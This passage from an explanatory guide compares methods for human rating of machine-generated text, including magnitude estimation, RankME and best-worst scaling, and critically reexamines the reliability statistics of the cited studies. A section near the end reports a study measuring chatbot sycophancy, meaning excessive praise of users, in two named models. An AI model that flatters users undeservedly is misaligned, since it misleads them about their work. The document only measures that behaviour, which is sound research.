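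Sprouse adapted this kind of test to sentences in 2011. According to Schütze and Sprouse's summary, participants could not make ratio comparisons of acceptability. One possible reason is that acceptability has no meaningful zero. It makes sense to call one line half as long as another because length has a true zero, but it's hard to say what a sentence with zero acceptability would be. Coherence has the same problem. However badly Response C fits the conversation, someone could write a response that fits worse.

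Participants could give every sentence a different number, but Schütze and Sprouse report that they reuse a small set of round numbers, often multiples of five or ten. If the reference sentence worked as a unit of measurement, changing it would change every score by the same factor, like switching from inches to centimetres. In *Magnitude Estimation and the (non-)Linearity of Acceptability Judgments*, a 2008 conference paper, Sprouse argued that this doesn't happen. Weskott and Fanselow explain that some patterns of acceptability shifted more than others when the reference changed. They add that the original psychophysics experiments used every stimulus as the reference in turn, which would take far too many judgements with sentences.

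Raters who pass the usual practice task, which uses line lengths, have shown that they can judge ratios of length, perhaps the easiest case, but they may still be unable to judge ratios of anything else. *Tests of the abilities to judge ratios of extensive and intensive sensory magnitudes* (2019) reports that a ratio model fitted people's judgements of length accurately but their judgements of heaviness and brightness inaccurately.

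Schütze and Sprouse suggest that participants may treat magnitude estimation as a rating scale with no upper end. Such a scale could still be useful, because if raters reliably give better texts higher numbers, the averages will rank the texts well enough, even if double the score doesn't mean twice as good.

### Magnitude estimation against five and seven points

Weskott and Fanselow tested whether the freer numbers of magnitude estimation carry more information. They used German word order because German speakers can put the object before the subject, though the result sounds worse out of context. In their first two experiments, students judged the same sentences in two sessions two weeks apart. In one session they called each sentence acceptable or unacceptable. In the other, some used a seven-point scale and others magnitude estimation. In the third experiment, 24 students used both the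 seven-point scale and magnitude estimation on sentences with three word orders.

The table gives the share of the variance in average scores that word order explained. If magnitude estimation is more informative, its share should be higher.

| | Seven points | Magnitude estimation |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, averages for each sentence | 96% | 98% |
| Experiment 2, averages for each sentence | 92% | 96% |
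| Experiment 3, averages for each sentence | 88% | 88% |
| Experiment 3, averages for each participant | 79% | 54% |

Even the yes-or-no judgements did well, at 95% in both groups in the first experiment and 91% and 83% in the second. Averaging across raters makes up for coarse answers. For example, the average of four people's ratings on a seven-point scale can take 25 values.

Magnitude estimation has a small lead in the first two rows, but Weskott and Fanselow attach no importance to it. That seems right, since each of those experiments had only eight sentences and different students used the two methods. The large gap in the last row favours the seven-point scale. Weskott and Fanselow suspect that the freedom to use any number caused it, though they admit this is partly speculation. A student whose numbers run from 1 to 1,000 will show a far bigger difference between two word orders than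 a student whose numbers run from 50 to 150. Averages for each sentence mix these students' numbers together, but averages for each participant don't.

However, they had only divided the scores by the reference's number and taken logarithms. They had not standardised each student's scores, which removes differences in spread, so the 54% may partly reflect how they prepared the data.

Langsford and colleagues compared the data with and without that step. They used 150 pairs of English sentences from a linguistics journal. Linguists had judged one sentence in each pair acceptable and the other unacceptable. Each crowdworker judged 40 sentences, using either magnitude estimation or five buttons ranging from "Bad" to "Good". After exclusions, each group had between 127 and 137 people. Some repeated the task after a short visual puzzle, and new participants provided another set of judgements.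 For each pair, the researchers tested whether the two sentences' scores differed significantly.

| Number of pairs, out of 150 | Five points, standardised | Magnitude estimation, logarithms only | Magnitude estimation, standardised logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusion changed when the same people repeated the task | 11 | 18 | 15 |
| Conclusion changed with new people | 17 | 28 | 21 |
| No significant difference in the first set of judgements | 24 | 44 | 35 |

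Standardising helped magnitude estimation more with new people (from 28 changes to 21) than with the same people (from 18 to 15). This is the pattern to expect if standardising removes a person's habits with numbers, because those habits stay much the same from one attempt to the next. The five-point scale still did better in every row of the table.

The evidence for a real difference is limited. Across all six measures in the study, which also included choices between two sentences, the number of changed conclusions did not differ significantly. The number of pairs without a significant difference did differ significantly, but 24 against 35 is a modest gap on its own. The two methods also had different participants, and the magnitude estimation page showed seven sentences in a scrolling list, while the five-point version showed one. Langsford and colleagues conclude that magnitude estimation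 performed better than they had expected but worse than most of the alternatives.

Schütze and Sprouse describe a growing consensus that the real benefit of magnitude estimation is that it lets people report more levels, though possibly with more variance. They also mention that it looks more sophisticated. For sentences judged one by one, neither experiment gives any reason to expect that it makes raters more consistent.

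### RankME

Novikova and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion with machine-written text. The three systems they studied, Slug2Slug, TGen and Sheffield NLP, were small neural networks of the kind common around 2017. They wrote restaurant descriptions from lists of facts. Given a name, a type of food, a price range and an area, a system might write "The Anchor is a cheap Italian restaurant by the river."

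The researchers took 100 outputs from each system and had three crowdworkers score every output using a six-point Likert-type scale, plain magnitude estimation, and RankME, the side-by-side version of magnitude estimation.

Raters judged three criteria:

- informativeness, or whether the text gave all the useful information in the list
- naturalness, or whether a native speaker could have produced it
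- quality, an overall judgement covering grammar, fluency, adequacy and anything else that mattered

In one set-up a rater judged all three criteria in a single task. In the other, each criterion had its own task, and raters who judged naturalness did not see the list of facts. The ICCs came out as follows:

| | Likert-type | Plain magnitude estimation | RankME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness, separate tasks | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
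| Quality, separate tasks | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Informativeness, separate tasks | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Naturalness, single task | 0.07 | −0.03 | 0.11 |
| Quality, single task | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Informativeness, single task | 0.93 | 0.59 | 0.72 |

With separate tasks, agreement rises from left to right on every criterion, though hardly at all for informativeness. This pattern doesn't hold with a single task, where agreement on naturalness and quality is no higher than 0.22 for any method, and the Likert-type scale has clearly the highest agreement on informativeness. Perhaps a fixed scale suits a criterion that is close to counting facts. A text with every fact gets a 6, whereas a rater who can choose any number has to decide whether a text missing one fact is worth 80 or 50.

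For quality, separating the tasks raised agreement on the Likert-type scale from 0.02 to 0.41. Switching from that scale to RankME then raised it to 0.68, a smaller gain. A team with poor agreement on overall quality might therefore try separate questions before a new scale.

Better agreement did not produce clearer rankings overall. Comparing three systems in pairs on three criteria gave nine comparisons. With separate tasks, the Likert-type scale found significant differences in six of them, and the two kinds of magnitude estimation found five each. Only RankME put all three systems in a clear order on quality, and only plain magnitude estimation did so on informativeness. Reducing the RankME scores to wins, losses and ties and ranking the systems with an algorithm called TrueSkill gave the same results as RankME. The Likert-type scale found the most differences because of naturalness,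 where it placed TGen below the other two systems and the other methods found no differences. That result should be treated with some caution because the ICC was 0.12.

### Free numbers, a reference and a side-by-side display

When the tasks were separate, moving from the Likert-type scale to plain magnitude estimation raised the ICC by 0.15 for naturalness, 0.19 for quality and 0.01 for informativeness. But this move both let raters choose their own numbers and gave them a reference text with a number attached, and the design can't separate the effects of these two changes. The reference might give raters a common standard, in which case it could help on a six-point scale too. It might also just pull their ratings towards its own number, which would raise agreement without improving their judgement.

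To separate the effect of free numbers from that of the reference, the researchers would have needed to test a six-point scale with a reference, or free numbers without one. Belz and Kow's line is close to the latter, and it was no more reliable than seven labelled points. This suggests that the freer format contributed little and the reference contributed more. But the linguistics experiments used both free numbers and a reference and showed no advantage over fixed points, so the gain may depend on the restaurant texts or on these crowdworkers.

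The effect of the side-by-side display is easier to assess, because plain magnitude estimation and RankME both use free numbers and a reference. Showing the outputs together raised the ICC by 0.15 for naturalness, 0.08 for quality and 0.03 for informativeness. It might help by making omissions obvious, such as when two descriptions of The Anchor mention the price and the third doesn't. The 0.03 increase could easily be chance, though, and Novikova and colleagues give no margins of error for their ICCs.

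They also did not try a side-by-side display with the six-point scale. It might have raised agreement on that scale just as much, in which case raters could have had most of the benefit without learning magnitude estimation. Nor do they report whether they calculated the ICCs from raw numbers, logarithms or standardised scores, a choice that mattered a good deal in the work of Langsford and colleagues.

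### Judging criteria together or separately

Researchers ask raters about several criteria because a system can do well on one and badly on another. If raters give much the same score on every criterion, the extra questions add little information. Novikova and colleagues therefore checked how strongly the criteria correlated in each set-up.

| Criteria and set-up | Likert-type | Plain magnitude estimation | RankME |
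|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness and quality, single task | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Naturalness and quality, separate tasks | −0.01 | −0.03 | −0.04 |
| Informativeness and quality, single task | 0.00 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Informativeness and quality, separate tasks | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Naturalness and informativeness, single task | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Naturalness and informativeness, separate tasks | −0.18 | −0.07 | −0.08 |

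When raters judged each criterion in a separate task, the correlation between naturalness and quality disappeared, but the one between informativeness and quality grew stronger. Naturalness and informativeness were barely related to begin with. Novikova and colleagues attribute these changes to the list of facts, which raters saw when they judged informativeness or quality but not when they judged naturalness. Raters can't tell that a smooth sentence leaves out the price unless they see the list, and when they do see it, they can easily end up judging overall quality by whether all the facts are there.

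The ICCs support this explanation. If the errors in two sets of scores are unrelated, noise limits how strongly the scores can correlate, and the highest correlation to expect is

√(reliability of the first × reliability of the second)

With RankME and separate tasks, the limit on the correlation between informativeness and quality is √(0.82 × 0.68), or 0.75, and the actual correlation was 0.74. The limit and the actual correlation are 0.69 and 0.71 for plain magnitude estimation, and 0.57 and 0.54 for the Likert-type scale. If the ICCs and the correlations describe the same scores, the two questions measured practically the same thing, and the one about overall quality added almost nothing.

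For naturalness and quality on the Likert-type scale in the single task, the formula gives a limit of √(0.07 × 0.02), or about 0.04, but the correlation was 0.54. Differences between the texts can't explain this, because the raters hardly agreed on any. The errors in the two scores must have been correlated, most likely because the same person gave both within moments, a link that separate tasks break. A lenient rater gives two high scores, and a good impression on one question can carry over to the next, which psychologists call a halo effect.

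For naturalness, though, the second set-up both separated the questions and hid the facts, so its results don't show how much each change achieved. A version with separate questions and visible facts would have shown this. Hiding the facts still makes sense for naturalness, since raters don't need them to decide whether a sentence sounds like a native speaker's.

Informativeness may be two criteria. Novikova and colleagues had raters tick one box if a text left out facts and another if it added facts that weren't in the list. TGen ranked first for missing information and Slug2Slug for added information. A single informativeness score mixes the two, which may be why RankME could not separate those systems on informativeness. The researchers suggest treating missing information as a separate criterion.

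## How does best-worst scaling work, and is it more reliable than rating?

Ratings and magnitude estimation both require raters to turn a judgement into a number, and individual raters do this differently. In best-worst scaling, raters only pick the best and worst items from a set, and the researcher calculates scores from many of these picks.

### From consumer choice to language

The method grew out of paired comparisons, which the psychologist L. L. Thurstone described in 1927. People see two items at a time and choose one, so harshness doesn't matter, but the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of items. *Best-worst scaling improves measurement of first impressions*, a psychology paper, gives the example of 50 items. Judging every pair takes 1,225 trials, whereas the paper's best-worst designs needed 50. (Researchers using paired comparisons can also skip pairs,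 so the real saving is often smaller.)

Jordan Louviere, who studied how people make choices, developed best-worst scaling around 1990. According to *WASSA-2017 Shared Task on Emotion Intensity* (2017), he built on Duncan Luce and Anthony Marley's work in mathematical psychology in the 1960s. Market researchers, who often call the method MaxDiff, use it to find out which products or advertising claims people prefer.

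Language researchers began using best-worst scaling in the 2010s, at first only for words and short phrases. For example, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) used it in *Capturing Reliable Fine-Grained Sentiment Associations by Crowdsourcing and Best–Worst Scaling* to score how positive or negative terms were in general English, English Twitter and Arabic Twitter.

### What two picks reveal

Picking the best and worst of four items orders five of the six possible pairs, because the best item ranks above the other three and the worst also ranks below the middle two. For a set of n items, the two picks order (n − 1) + (n − 2), or 2n − 3, pairs.

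| Items in the set | Pairs | Pairs that two picks order |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 6 | 5 |
| 5 | 10 | 7 |
| 6 | 15 | 9 |

With larger sets, the same two picks rank more pairs of items, but the rater has more to read. *Taboo language across the globe*, a study of single words in many countries, cites research by the psychologist Geoff Hollis that found six items per set to be best, rather than the usual four. (It gives the number of pairs ranked by two picks from six words as ten, but the correct number is nine, because the pair of best and worst should be counted only once.) In another variant, which Han and colleagues mention, raters pick the best and worst items, then do the same with the remaining items, and so on.

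### Building the tuples and counting the picks

Researchers usually build between 1.5 and 2 tuples for every item. Each tuple has four places, so each item appears in six to eight of them. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *The Effect of Negators, Modals, and Degree Adverbs on Sentiment Composition*, drew their tuples at random under four rules:

- no two tuples contain the same four items
- no item appears twice in a tuple
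- every item appears in about the same number of tuples
- every pair of items meets in about the same number of tuples

When the list is long, most pairs of items never appear in the same tuple. In a study of 3,207 terms, the 6,414 tuples contained fewer than 1% of the possible pairs. The other pairs are linked only indirectly, through an item that appeared with both or through a longer chain of such items.

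The usual score is a simple count:

score = (times picked as best − times picked as worst) / times shown

The score runs from −1 to 1. Suppose seven systems answer the stranded traveller, and a rater who never makes a mistake would rank the responses from 1 (best) to 7 (worst). Seven tuples are enough to show each response four times and each pair twice.

| Responses in the tuple | Best | Worst |
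|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4, 7 | 1 | 7 |
| 1, 2, 5, 6 | 1 | 6 |
| 1, 3, 4, 6 | 1 | 6 |
| 1, 3, 5, 7 | 1 | 7 |
| 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2 | 5 |
| 2, 3, 6, 7 | 2 | 7 |
| 4, 5, 6, 7 | 4 | 7 |

Counting the picks gives these scores:

| Response | Times best | Times worst | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | −0.25 |
| 6 | 0 | 2 | −0.50 |
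| 7 | 0 | 4 | −1.00 |

Response 4 scores higher than response 3, although the rater prefers 3. The two appeared together in two tuples, but both times they ranked in the middle, and the rater picks only the best and the worst. Response 4 was also picked as best in the one tuple where all the other responses were worse. A rater who preferred 4 to 3 would have made the same picks, so no scoring method could recover the right order from them. Two more tuples, each containing both responses and two weaker ones, would put response 3 ahead by 0.33 to 0.17.

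This is one reason to build more tuples than there are items. Another is that scores from few picks are coarse, since an item shown four times can have only nine different scores.

### Logit models, Elo and value learning

Counting doesn't account for the quality of the other items in a tuple. If an item often appears with excellent ones, raters will pick it as best less often than its quality warrants.

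A logit model takes the neighbours into account. It assumes that each item has an underlying strength u, and that the chance of a rater picking item i as best is

e^(u of item i) / sum of e^u over all the items in the tuple

For the worst pick, the model reverses the signs of the strengths. If one item is one unit stronger than three others of equal strength, the model gives it a 48% chance of being picked as best and an 11% chance of being picked as worst. A computer finds the strengths that make the actual picks most likely.

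In a balanced design, where every item appears equally often and every pair of items appears together equally often, the shortcut formula ln((1 + s) / (1 − s)) converts a counting score s into a logit score. A counting score of 0.25 becomes 0.51, and a score of 0.50 becomes 1.10. The conversion keeps the items in the same order, so it doesn't help anyone who only wants a ranking. Kiritchenko and Mohammad cite evidence that counting gives results similar to those of more sophisticated models, and they used counting themselves.

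Balanced designs become impractical with long lists. *Calculating Aggregate Scores*, a guide to the software package bwsTools, says that 150 items would be too many for any one participant and suggests Elo scores instead. Elo, a rating system from chess, treats each pair of items whose order is determined by the best and worst picks as a match. The winner takes points from the loser, and takes more if the result was unexpected. By default, bwsTools' *elo* function limits the transfer to 30 points per match, following Hollis. If two items start with equal scores, the winner gains 15. An item with 1,200 points gains about 7 if it beats one with 1,000, and loses about 23 if it is beaten. The order of the matches affects the result, so the software repeats the calculation with the matches shuffled.

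Hollis compared five scoring methods in 2018, mainly by simulating raters, and generally preferred one called value learning. It gives each item a value between 0 and 1, which moves towards 1 after a win and towards 0 after a loss. As with Elo, a surprising result moves the value further. *Adding volition to word processing* used value learning to score how useful 80,000 English words and expressions are to know. Participants saw six at a time, and the researchers collected their picks in three batches, each with six observations per item. Scores from different batches correlated at 0.57, which implies a reliability of 0.80 for the three combined. Scores from a single batch were visibly coarse.

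For a few hundred texts in well-balanced tuples, counting is probably good enough. The other methods are most useful when some texts were compared with much stronger texts than others were.

### What a score means

A best-worst score shows how an item ranks relative to the other items in the study. Each tuple adds one best pick and one worst pick, so the scores add up to zero if all items appear equally often. If a rater could rank seven very poor responses, they would get the same scores as seven excellent ones, including 1.00 for the top-ranked response.

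The spread of the scores gives some indication of whether raters could tell the items apart, but not of whether the items are good. If raters picked at random, each item's expected score would be zero, but chance would still spread the scores, with a standard deviation of about 0.35 after four showings of each item and 0.08 after eighty.

An advertising study by Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *Accelerate Creation of Product Claims Using Generative AI*, shows how easily this can mislead. They tested product claims on consumers in three rounds of 30 claims each. People wrote the claims for the first round, and a language model wrote the rest, using examples from earlier results. A claim's score was the percentage of times consumers picked it as best when it was shown. The share of claims scoring above a fixed cut-off for "highly appealing" rose from 20% to 33% and then to 100%.

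Liang and colleagues treat this result as a surprisingly strong improvement, even though the average score in a round cannot improve. For example, if consumers see five claims at a time and all claims appear equally often, the average is always 20%. All 30 claims can pass the cut-off only if the cut-off is below the average and consumers pick the claims about equally often. The picks would even out if the claims had become more alike, and Liang and colleagues mention that too much instruction made the model repetitive. Putting the human-written and machine-written claims in the same tuples would have shown which were better.

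The same problem arises within a study if the tuples never mix certain items. *From Perception to Punchline* (2025), a paper on generating memes, compares memes only within groups because humour is hard to compare between contexts. It does not put the groups on a common scale. For chatbots, a researcher might build each tuple from responses to one conversation. The scores would then show which systems did well in each conversation, but not which conversations the systems handled well overall.

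Researchers who need to know whether an item is good enough can use anchored best-worst scaling, which ties the scores to a threshold, such as the line between buying and not buying. Sawtooth Software's *How Good Is Best-Worst Scaling?* recommends it for this purpose. However, people have to answer extra questions about individual items, which brings back some of the problems the comparisons were meant to avoid.

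### Kiritchenko and Mohammad's experiment

The best-known evidence that best-worst scaling is more reliable than rating comes from Kiritchenko and Mohammad, who had crowdworkers judge how positive or negative 3,207 English terms were. About half the terms were single words, and the rest were short phrases with a negator ("nothing wrong"), a modal verb ("would be very easy") or an adverb of degree ("increasingly difficult").

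With the rating scale, 20 workers scored each term from −4 to 4. With best-worst scaling, ten workers judged each of 6,414 tuples, and each term appeared in eight tuples. Each method used 64,140 judgements, counting the best and worst picks from a tuple as one judgement. All workers were native English speakers in the United States, and the researchers discarded the answers of anyone who got fewer than 70% of the check questions right.

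The table gives each method's split-half reliability. The last column shows how well the two methods' full sets of scores agreed.

| Terms | Number | Reliability, best-worst | Reliability, rating | Correlation between methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,207 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Single words | 1,621 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Phrases with an adverb | 724 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Phrases with a modal | 418 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
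| Phrases with a negator | 444 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Negative phrases with a negator | 326 | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| Positive phrases with a negator | 83 | 0.79 | 0.17 | −0.05 |

Best-worst scaling was more reliable than the rating scale for every kind of term. The overall difference was small but statistically significant, and it was larger with fewer judgements. Best-worst scaling reached a split-half reliability of 0.95 with three judgements per term in each half, while the rating scale needed ten.

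The gap is widest for positive phrases with a negator, such as "nothing wrong". Workers seem to have found these phrases hard to place on the scale, since their ratings of the same phrase had a standard deviation of 1.17, compared with 0.81 for all terms. Some workers may read such a phrase as mild praise, and others as only the absence of a fault. The phrases were also close together on the scale. If ten ratings with that much scatter give a reliability of 0.17, the phrases' true scores had a standard deviation of only about 0.17 points on a nine-point scale.

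The choice of method also matters, even with all the data. After converting both sets of scores to a range of 0 to 1, Kiritchenko and Mohammad found that a term's rating and best-worst scores differed by 0.08 on average, and its two ranks by 264 places. With three judgements per term, the average difference in rank was 397 places.

### Why 0.98 may be too high

The comparison unfairly favours best-worst scaling because the researchers split the workers into two halves but had both judge the same tuples. If "nothing wrong" were grouped by chance with very positive words, both halves would give it a low score. Their agreement would raise the split-half reliability, even though it came from the choice of tuples rather than from the phrase itself.

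Chance in how terms are grouped can affect their scores considerably. If a term is exactly in the middle of the ranking and the other three terms in its tuple are drawn at random, there is a one in eight chance that all three are less positive, and the same chance that all three are more positive. Over eight tuples, the scores of such terms would have a standard deviation of about 0.18 even if workers made no errors, and two equally positive terms would differ by about 0.2 on average. Kiritchenko and Mohammad estimate in their companion paper that people can perceive a difference in sentiment once the scores are about 0.07 apart.

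The same calculation for the whole list gives a correlation of about 0.90 between scores from two draws of tuples, even if workers make no mistakes. Real workers are less decisive, which reduces the effect of the draw, so the true correlation could be higher. But the published 0.98 shows only that a new group of workers would reproduce the scores on the same tuples. With new tuples, the lead of 0.98 over 0.95 could disappear.

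The problem is worse for terms that are nearly equal, because luck then makes up more of the difference between their scores. The problem could account for much of the 0.79 for positive phrases with a negator. The correlation of −0.05 between the methods is further evidence of this, because it could have been as high as about 0.5 given the reliability of the two full sets of scores. The rating scale also did poorly, since it barely separated these phrases.

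Kiritchenko and Mohammad found the same reliability with one, one and a half or two tuples per term, as long as the total number of judgements was the same. They concluded that researchers can improve reliability either by building more tuples or by having more people judge each one. But because the tuples are shared, their measure doesn't capture the chance variation in which terms are grouped together, which only new tuples can reduce. With a fixed budget, it is safer to build more tuples and have fewer people judge each one.

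### Other limits of the experiment

Judging a tuple of four terms takes more work than rating one term. Best-worst scaling reached a reliability of 0.95 with three judgements per term, but workers saw each term twelve times because every tuple contains four. With the rating scale, they saw each term ten times. The extra reading hardly matters for single words, but it matters a great deal for texts that take a minute to read.

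The items were also short, only words and phrases. The advantage of best-worst scaling was larger for phrases than for words, and Kiritchenko and Mohammad suggest that it grows with linguistic complexity. This may not extend to paragraphs, because a rater can hold four phrases in mind at once but may have forgotten the first of four paragraphs by the time they finish the last.

The experiment also did not show which scores were more accurate, because there is no independent measure of how positive a word is. Kiritchenko and Mohammad point out that existing word lists were made with either rating scales or best-worst scaling. The average ratings correlated at 0.94 and 0.96 with ratings from two earlier studies, but those studies also used rating scales.

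Critics of rating scales often cite the finding that workers changed 37% of their ratings on a second attempt. The changed ratings moved by 1.27 points on average, and changes were more common after a longer gap. However, the researchers repeated only the ratings and did not ask anyone to judge the same tuple twice. *Best-worst scaling improves measurement of first impressions* therefore wrongly credits them with showing that best-worst scaling makes individuals more consistent over time.

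### How well raters agree on their picks

In the sentiment experiment, 80% of the picks matched the most common answer for that tuple. People agree less about longer texts. *Quantification of Biodiversity from Historical Survey Text with LLM-based Best-Worst Scaling* (2025) had two pairs of people pick the best and worst of several passages. It measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.56 and 0.51 for the best passage, 0.62 and 0.65 for the worst, and about 0.40 for both picks together.

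Aggregated scores can still be consistent when individual picks are not, though this varies a lot between datasets. For *SemEval-2024 Task 1* (2024), raters used best-worst scaling to judge how closely sentences in African and Asian languages were related in meaning, and split-half reliability ranged from 0.64 to 0.96. The paper calls this high, but 0.64 is well below what Kiritchenko and Mohammad obtained with ordinary ratings of words, so using best-worst scaling does not in itself make scores reliable.

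### Measuring how strongly chatbots praise their users

*Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, June 2026) applied best-worst scaling to the output of recent models. To measure how often chatbots praise users more than they deserve, the researchers first needed to measure how strong the praise was. Two of them judged sets of four sentences of praise, picking the most and least intense in each. They judged 718 sets, enough for about 360 to 480 sentences at the usual rate of 1.5 to 2 sets per sentence.

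Best-worst scaling works well for measuring intensity. Raters find it hard to decide whether "Good observation" deserves a 2 or a 3, but they can easily see that it is weaker than "You're brilliant." The sentences are also short enough to compare four at a time.

Vennemeyer and colleagues computed the usual counting score and rescaled it to run from 1 to 7, to check a language model's ratings of the same sentences. The model's agreement with the human labels was 0.62 on a version of kappa that penalises large differences more. The researchers then used the model to rate praise in thousands of responses, and found excessive praise in 15.1% of those from GPT-5.4 and 12.0% of those from Claude Sonnet 4.6.

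The converted scores are still relative, even though they look like ordinary ratings. A 7 marks the most intense praise in this collection and a 1 the least intense, which was roughly "Yes, that's correct." If the researchers had included sentences from a much more effusive chatbot, the same remarks would have received lower scores. To place a later model's praise on this scale, researchers would have to compare its sentences with some of the original ones.

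## Which method works best for judging dialogue systems?

Most experiments compare two rating methods, often on words or single sentences. Santhanam and Shaikh tested all three on the same chatbot responses. They concluded that magnitude estimation, which they call a continuous scale, produces more consistent ratings than Likert-type scales or ranking, but their results support this for only one of the two versions of magnitude estimation they used. For whole conversations, researchers have mostly compared ratings with pairwise choices, and neither has performed better in every study.

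### Three methods on the same 150 responses

Three small neural models each replied to the same 50 Reddit conversations. Each method had its own group of 40 crowdworkers, who judged the replies for readability and coherence.

The two versions of magnitude estimation differed in the value given to the reference, which was the reply a Reddit user had written. In one version the value was always 100. In the other, a formula calculated it for each conversation. For readability the formula was Flesch Reading Ease, which is based on counts of words, syllables and sentences. Santhanam and Shaikh added the calculated version to find out whether a constant 100 influences raters.

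| | Likert-type | Reference fixed at 100 | Reference set by formula | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readability, consistency | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Coherence, consistency | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Readability, absolute agreement | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Coherence, absolute agreement | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Average time to finish, in minutes | 33 | 42.8 | 43 | 32.5 |

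The fixed reference had the highest ICC in every row, though raters took about ten minutes longer with it than with the Likert-type scale. The evidence for continuous scales in general is weaker. Santhanam and Shaikh write that the Likert-type scale had the lowest consistency and agreement, but its consistency was the second highest of the four for coherence and tied with ranking for readability.

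The "not significant" label on the consistency of 0.95 for readability is probably a mistake. For averaged scores, a consistency of 0.95 means the mean square for items is 20 times the mean square for error. With 40 raters, a ratio that large would be significant even if they had judged only three items.

The Likert-type scale comes last on absolute agreement, but the comparison looks unfair. For both versions of magnitude estimation, absolute agreement equals consistency, and in several of the paper's subgroup results it is 0.01 higher, which happens only when raters' averages differ by less than chance would make them differ. Santhanam and Shaikh normalised the magnitude estimates on a logarithmic scale, which very probably gave every rater the same average and so removed differences in harshness before agreement was measured. They seem not to have normalised the Likert-type scores. Subtracting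 each rater's mean from those scores too would have closed the gap between 0.59 and 0.75.

### What the ranking could not pick up

Santhanam and Shaikh call their ranking condition best-worst scaling, but raters just put three responses in order. Researchers who use best-worst scaling normally show raters sets of four and repeat each item across several different sets, which this study did not do. The result is therefore weak evidence about best-worst scaling as it is normally used.

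Ranking also tends to lower the ICC. Suppose all three responses to one conversation are nonsense and all three to another are fine. People who give ratings can show this difference, and their agreement about it raises the ICC, but people who rank can't show it because they have to assign first, second and third place in both conversations.

If half of the real variance among the 150 responses lay between conversations, losing that half would lower an ICC of 0.75 to 0.60, even with the same amount of noise. So raters may have judged better when ranking than when using the Likert-type scale, although both methods had an ICC of 0.75.

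Differences between conversations don't help in choosing a system, because every system responded to the same conversations. A better test of the methods would be how clearly each one separated the three systems, but Santhanam and Shaikh do not report the systems' scores.

### Two criteria or one impression?

The correlation between readability and coherence was 0.79 with the fixed reference, 0.77 with the formula-set reference, 0.5 with ranking and 0.1 on the Likert-type scale.

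A response can be easy to read and still have nothing to do with the conversation, like response C about graduations and trains. A correlation of 0.79 between the two ratings suggests that people using magnitude estimation formed one overall impression of a response and typed similar numbers for both questions. Raters may agree more easily on a general impression than on two separate qualities, which could account for some of the high ICCs.

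Noise doesn't explain the correlation of only 0.1 between readability and coherence in the Likert-type ratings. If the correlations were calculated from averaged scores, ratings this reliable could have correlated at up to √(0.75 × 0.83), or 0.79. The raters apparently treated readability and coherence as different things, so a team that wants a separate score for each might reasonably prefer the Likert-type ratings to the more consistent ones.

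### Fast raters and experienced raters

Santhanam and Shaikh also split each group of 40 by speed and by experience. They list time taken in their abstract among the factors that improve consistency, and in their results section they describe faster raters as more consistent with every method except the fixed reference. The Likert-type figures don't fully support this, since consistency for coherence was 0.74 among the slower raters and 0.66 among the faster ones.

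Group size distorts all of these comparisons. The ICCs very probably measure the consistency of ratings averaged over raters, so a smaller group looks less consistent even if its members are just as good. In all eight splits by speed (four methods and two criteria), both groups had a lower ICC than the full panel, which fits this explanation.

Inverting the Spearman-Brown formula gives the single-rater ICC implied by each figure. The table shows the results for consistency, with readability first and coherence second. These values were calculated for this comparison and are not reported by Santhanam and Shaikh.

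| | Slower | Faster | Had evaluated chatbots before | Had not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likert-type | 0.08, 0.16 | 0.06, 0.07 | 0.05, 0.04 | 0.09, 0.15 |
| Reference fixed at 100 | 0.45, 0.26 | 0.23, 0.19 | 0.08, 0.12 | 0.37, 0.26 |
| Reference set by formula | 0.06, 0.08 | 0.15, 0.11 | 0.05, 0.06 | 0.18, 0.13 |
| Ranking | 0.09, 0.10 | 0.07, 0.12 | 0.08, 0.12 | 0.08, 0.09 |

After this adjustment, the odd finding that faster raters do better mostly disappears. The slower raters were more consistent than the faster ones with both the Likert-type scale and the fixed reference. The faster raters were better on both criteria only with the formula-set reference.

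The effect of experience is harder to dismiss, because raters who had never evaluated a chatbot's output still look more consistent than those who had, with every method except ranking. But the widest gap, 0.08 against 0.37 with the fixed reference, depends on only seven experienced raters, so one or two careless people could have caused it.

Agreement is still higher with the fixed reference when it is estimated for single raters. Across all 40, the implied ICC for readability is 0.32 with the fixed reference and 0.07 on the Likert-type scale, and for coherence it is 0.22 and 0.11. Panel size therefore does not explain the higher agreement, but it could still come from the reference itself rather than from better judgement.

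### Does a reference help raters or bias them?

Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh (2020), in *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents*, tested for anchoring, people's tendency to stay close to the first number they see. They had 77 crowdworkers judge responses to 50 Reddit conversations using any numbers they chose. About half saw a human reply scored at 100 as a reference, and the others saw no reference. The workers answered two questions, either on one screen or on separate screens, which made four groups of 18 to 22 people.

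Raters who saw the reference gave scores closer to 100. The average was 73 with it and 59 without it when the questions shared a screen, and 69 against 61 when they did not. The ICCs changed as follows:

| | No reference | With reference |
|---|---|---|
| Readability, shared screen | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Coherence, shared screen | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Readability, separate screens | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Coherence, separate screens | 0.15 | 0.73 |

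Consistency rose in three of the four comparisons, and Santhanam and colleagues suggest that anchoring may be responsible. But a pull towards 100 would not raise the ICC by itself. If everyone moved every score a third of the way to 100, the real differences and the noise would shrink by the same proportion, and the ICC would stay the same.

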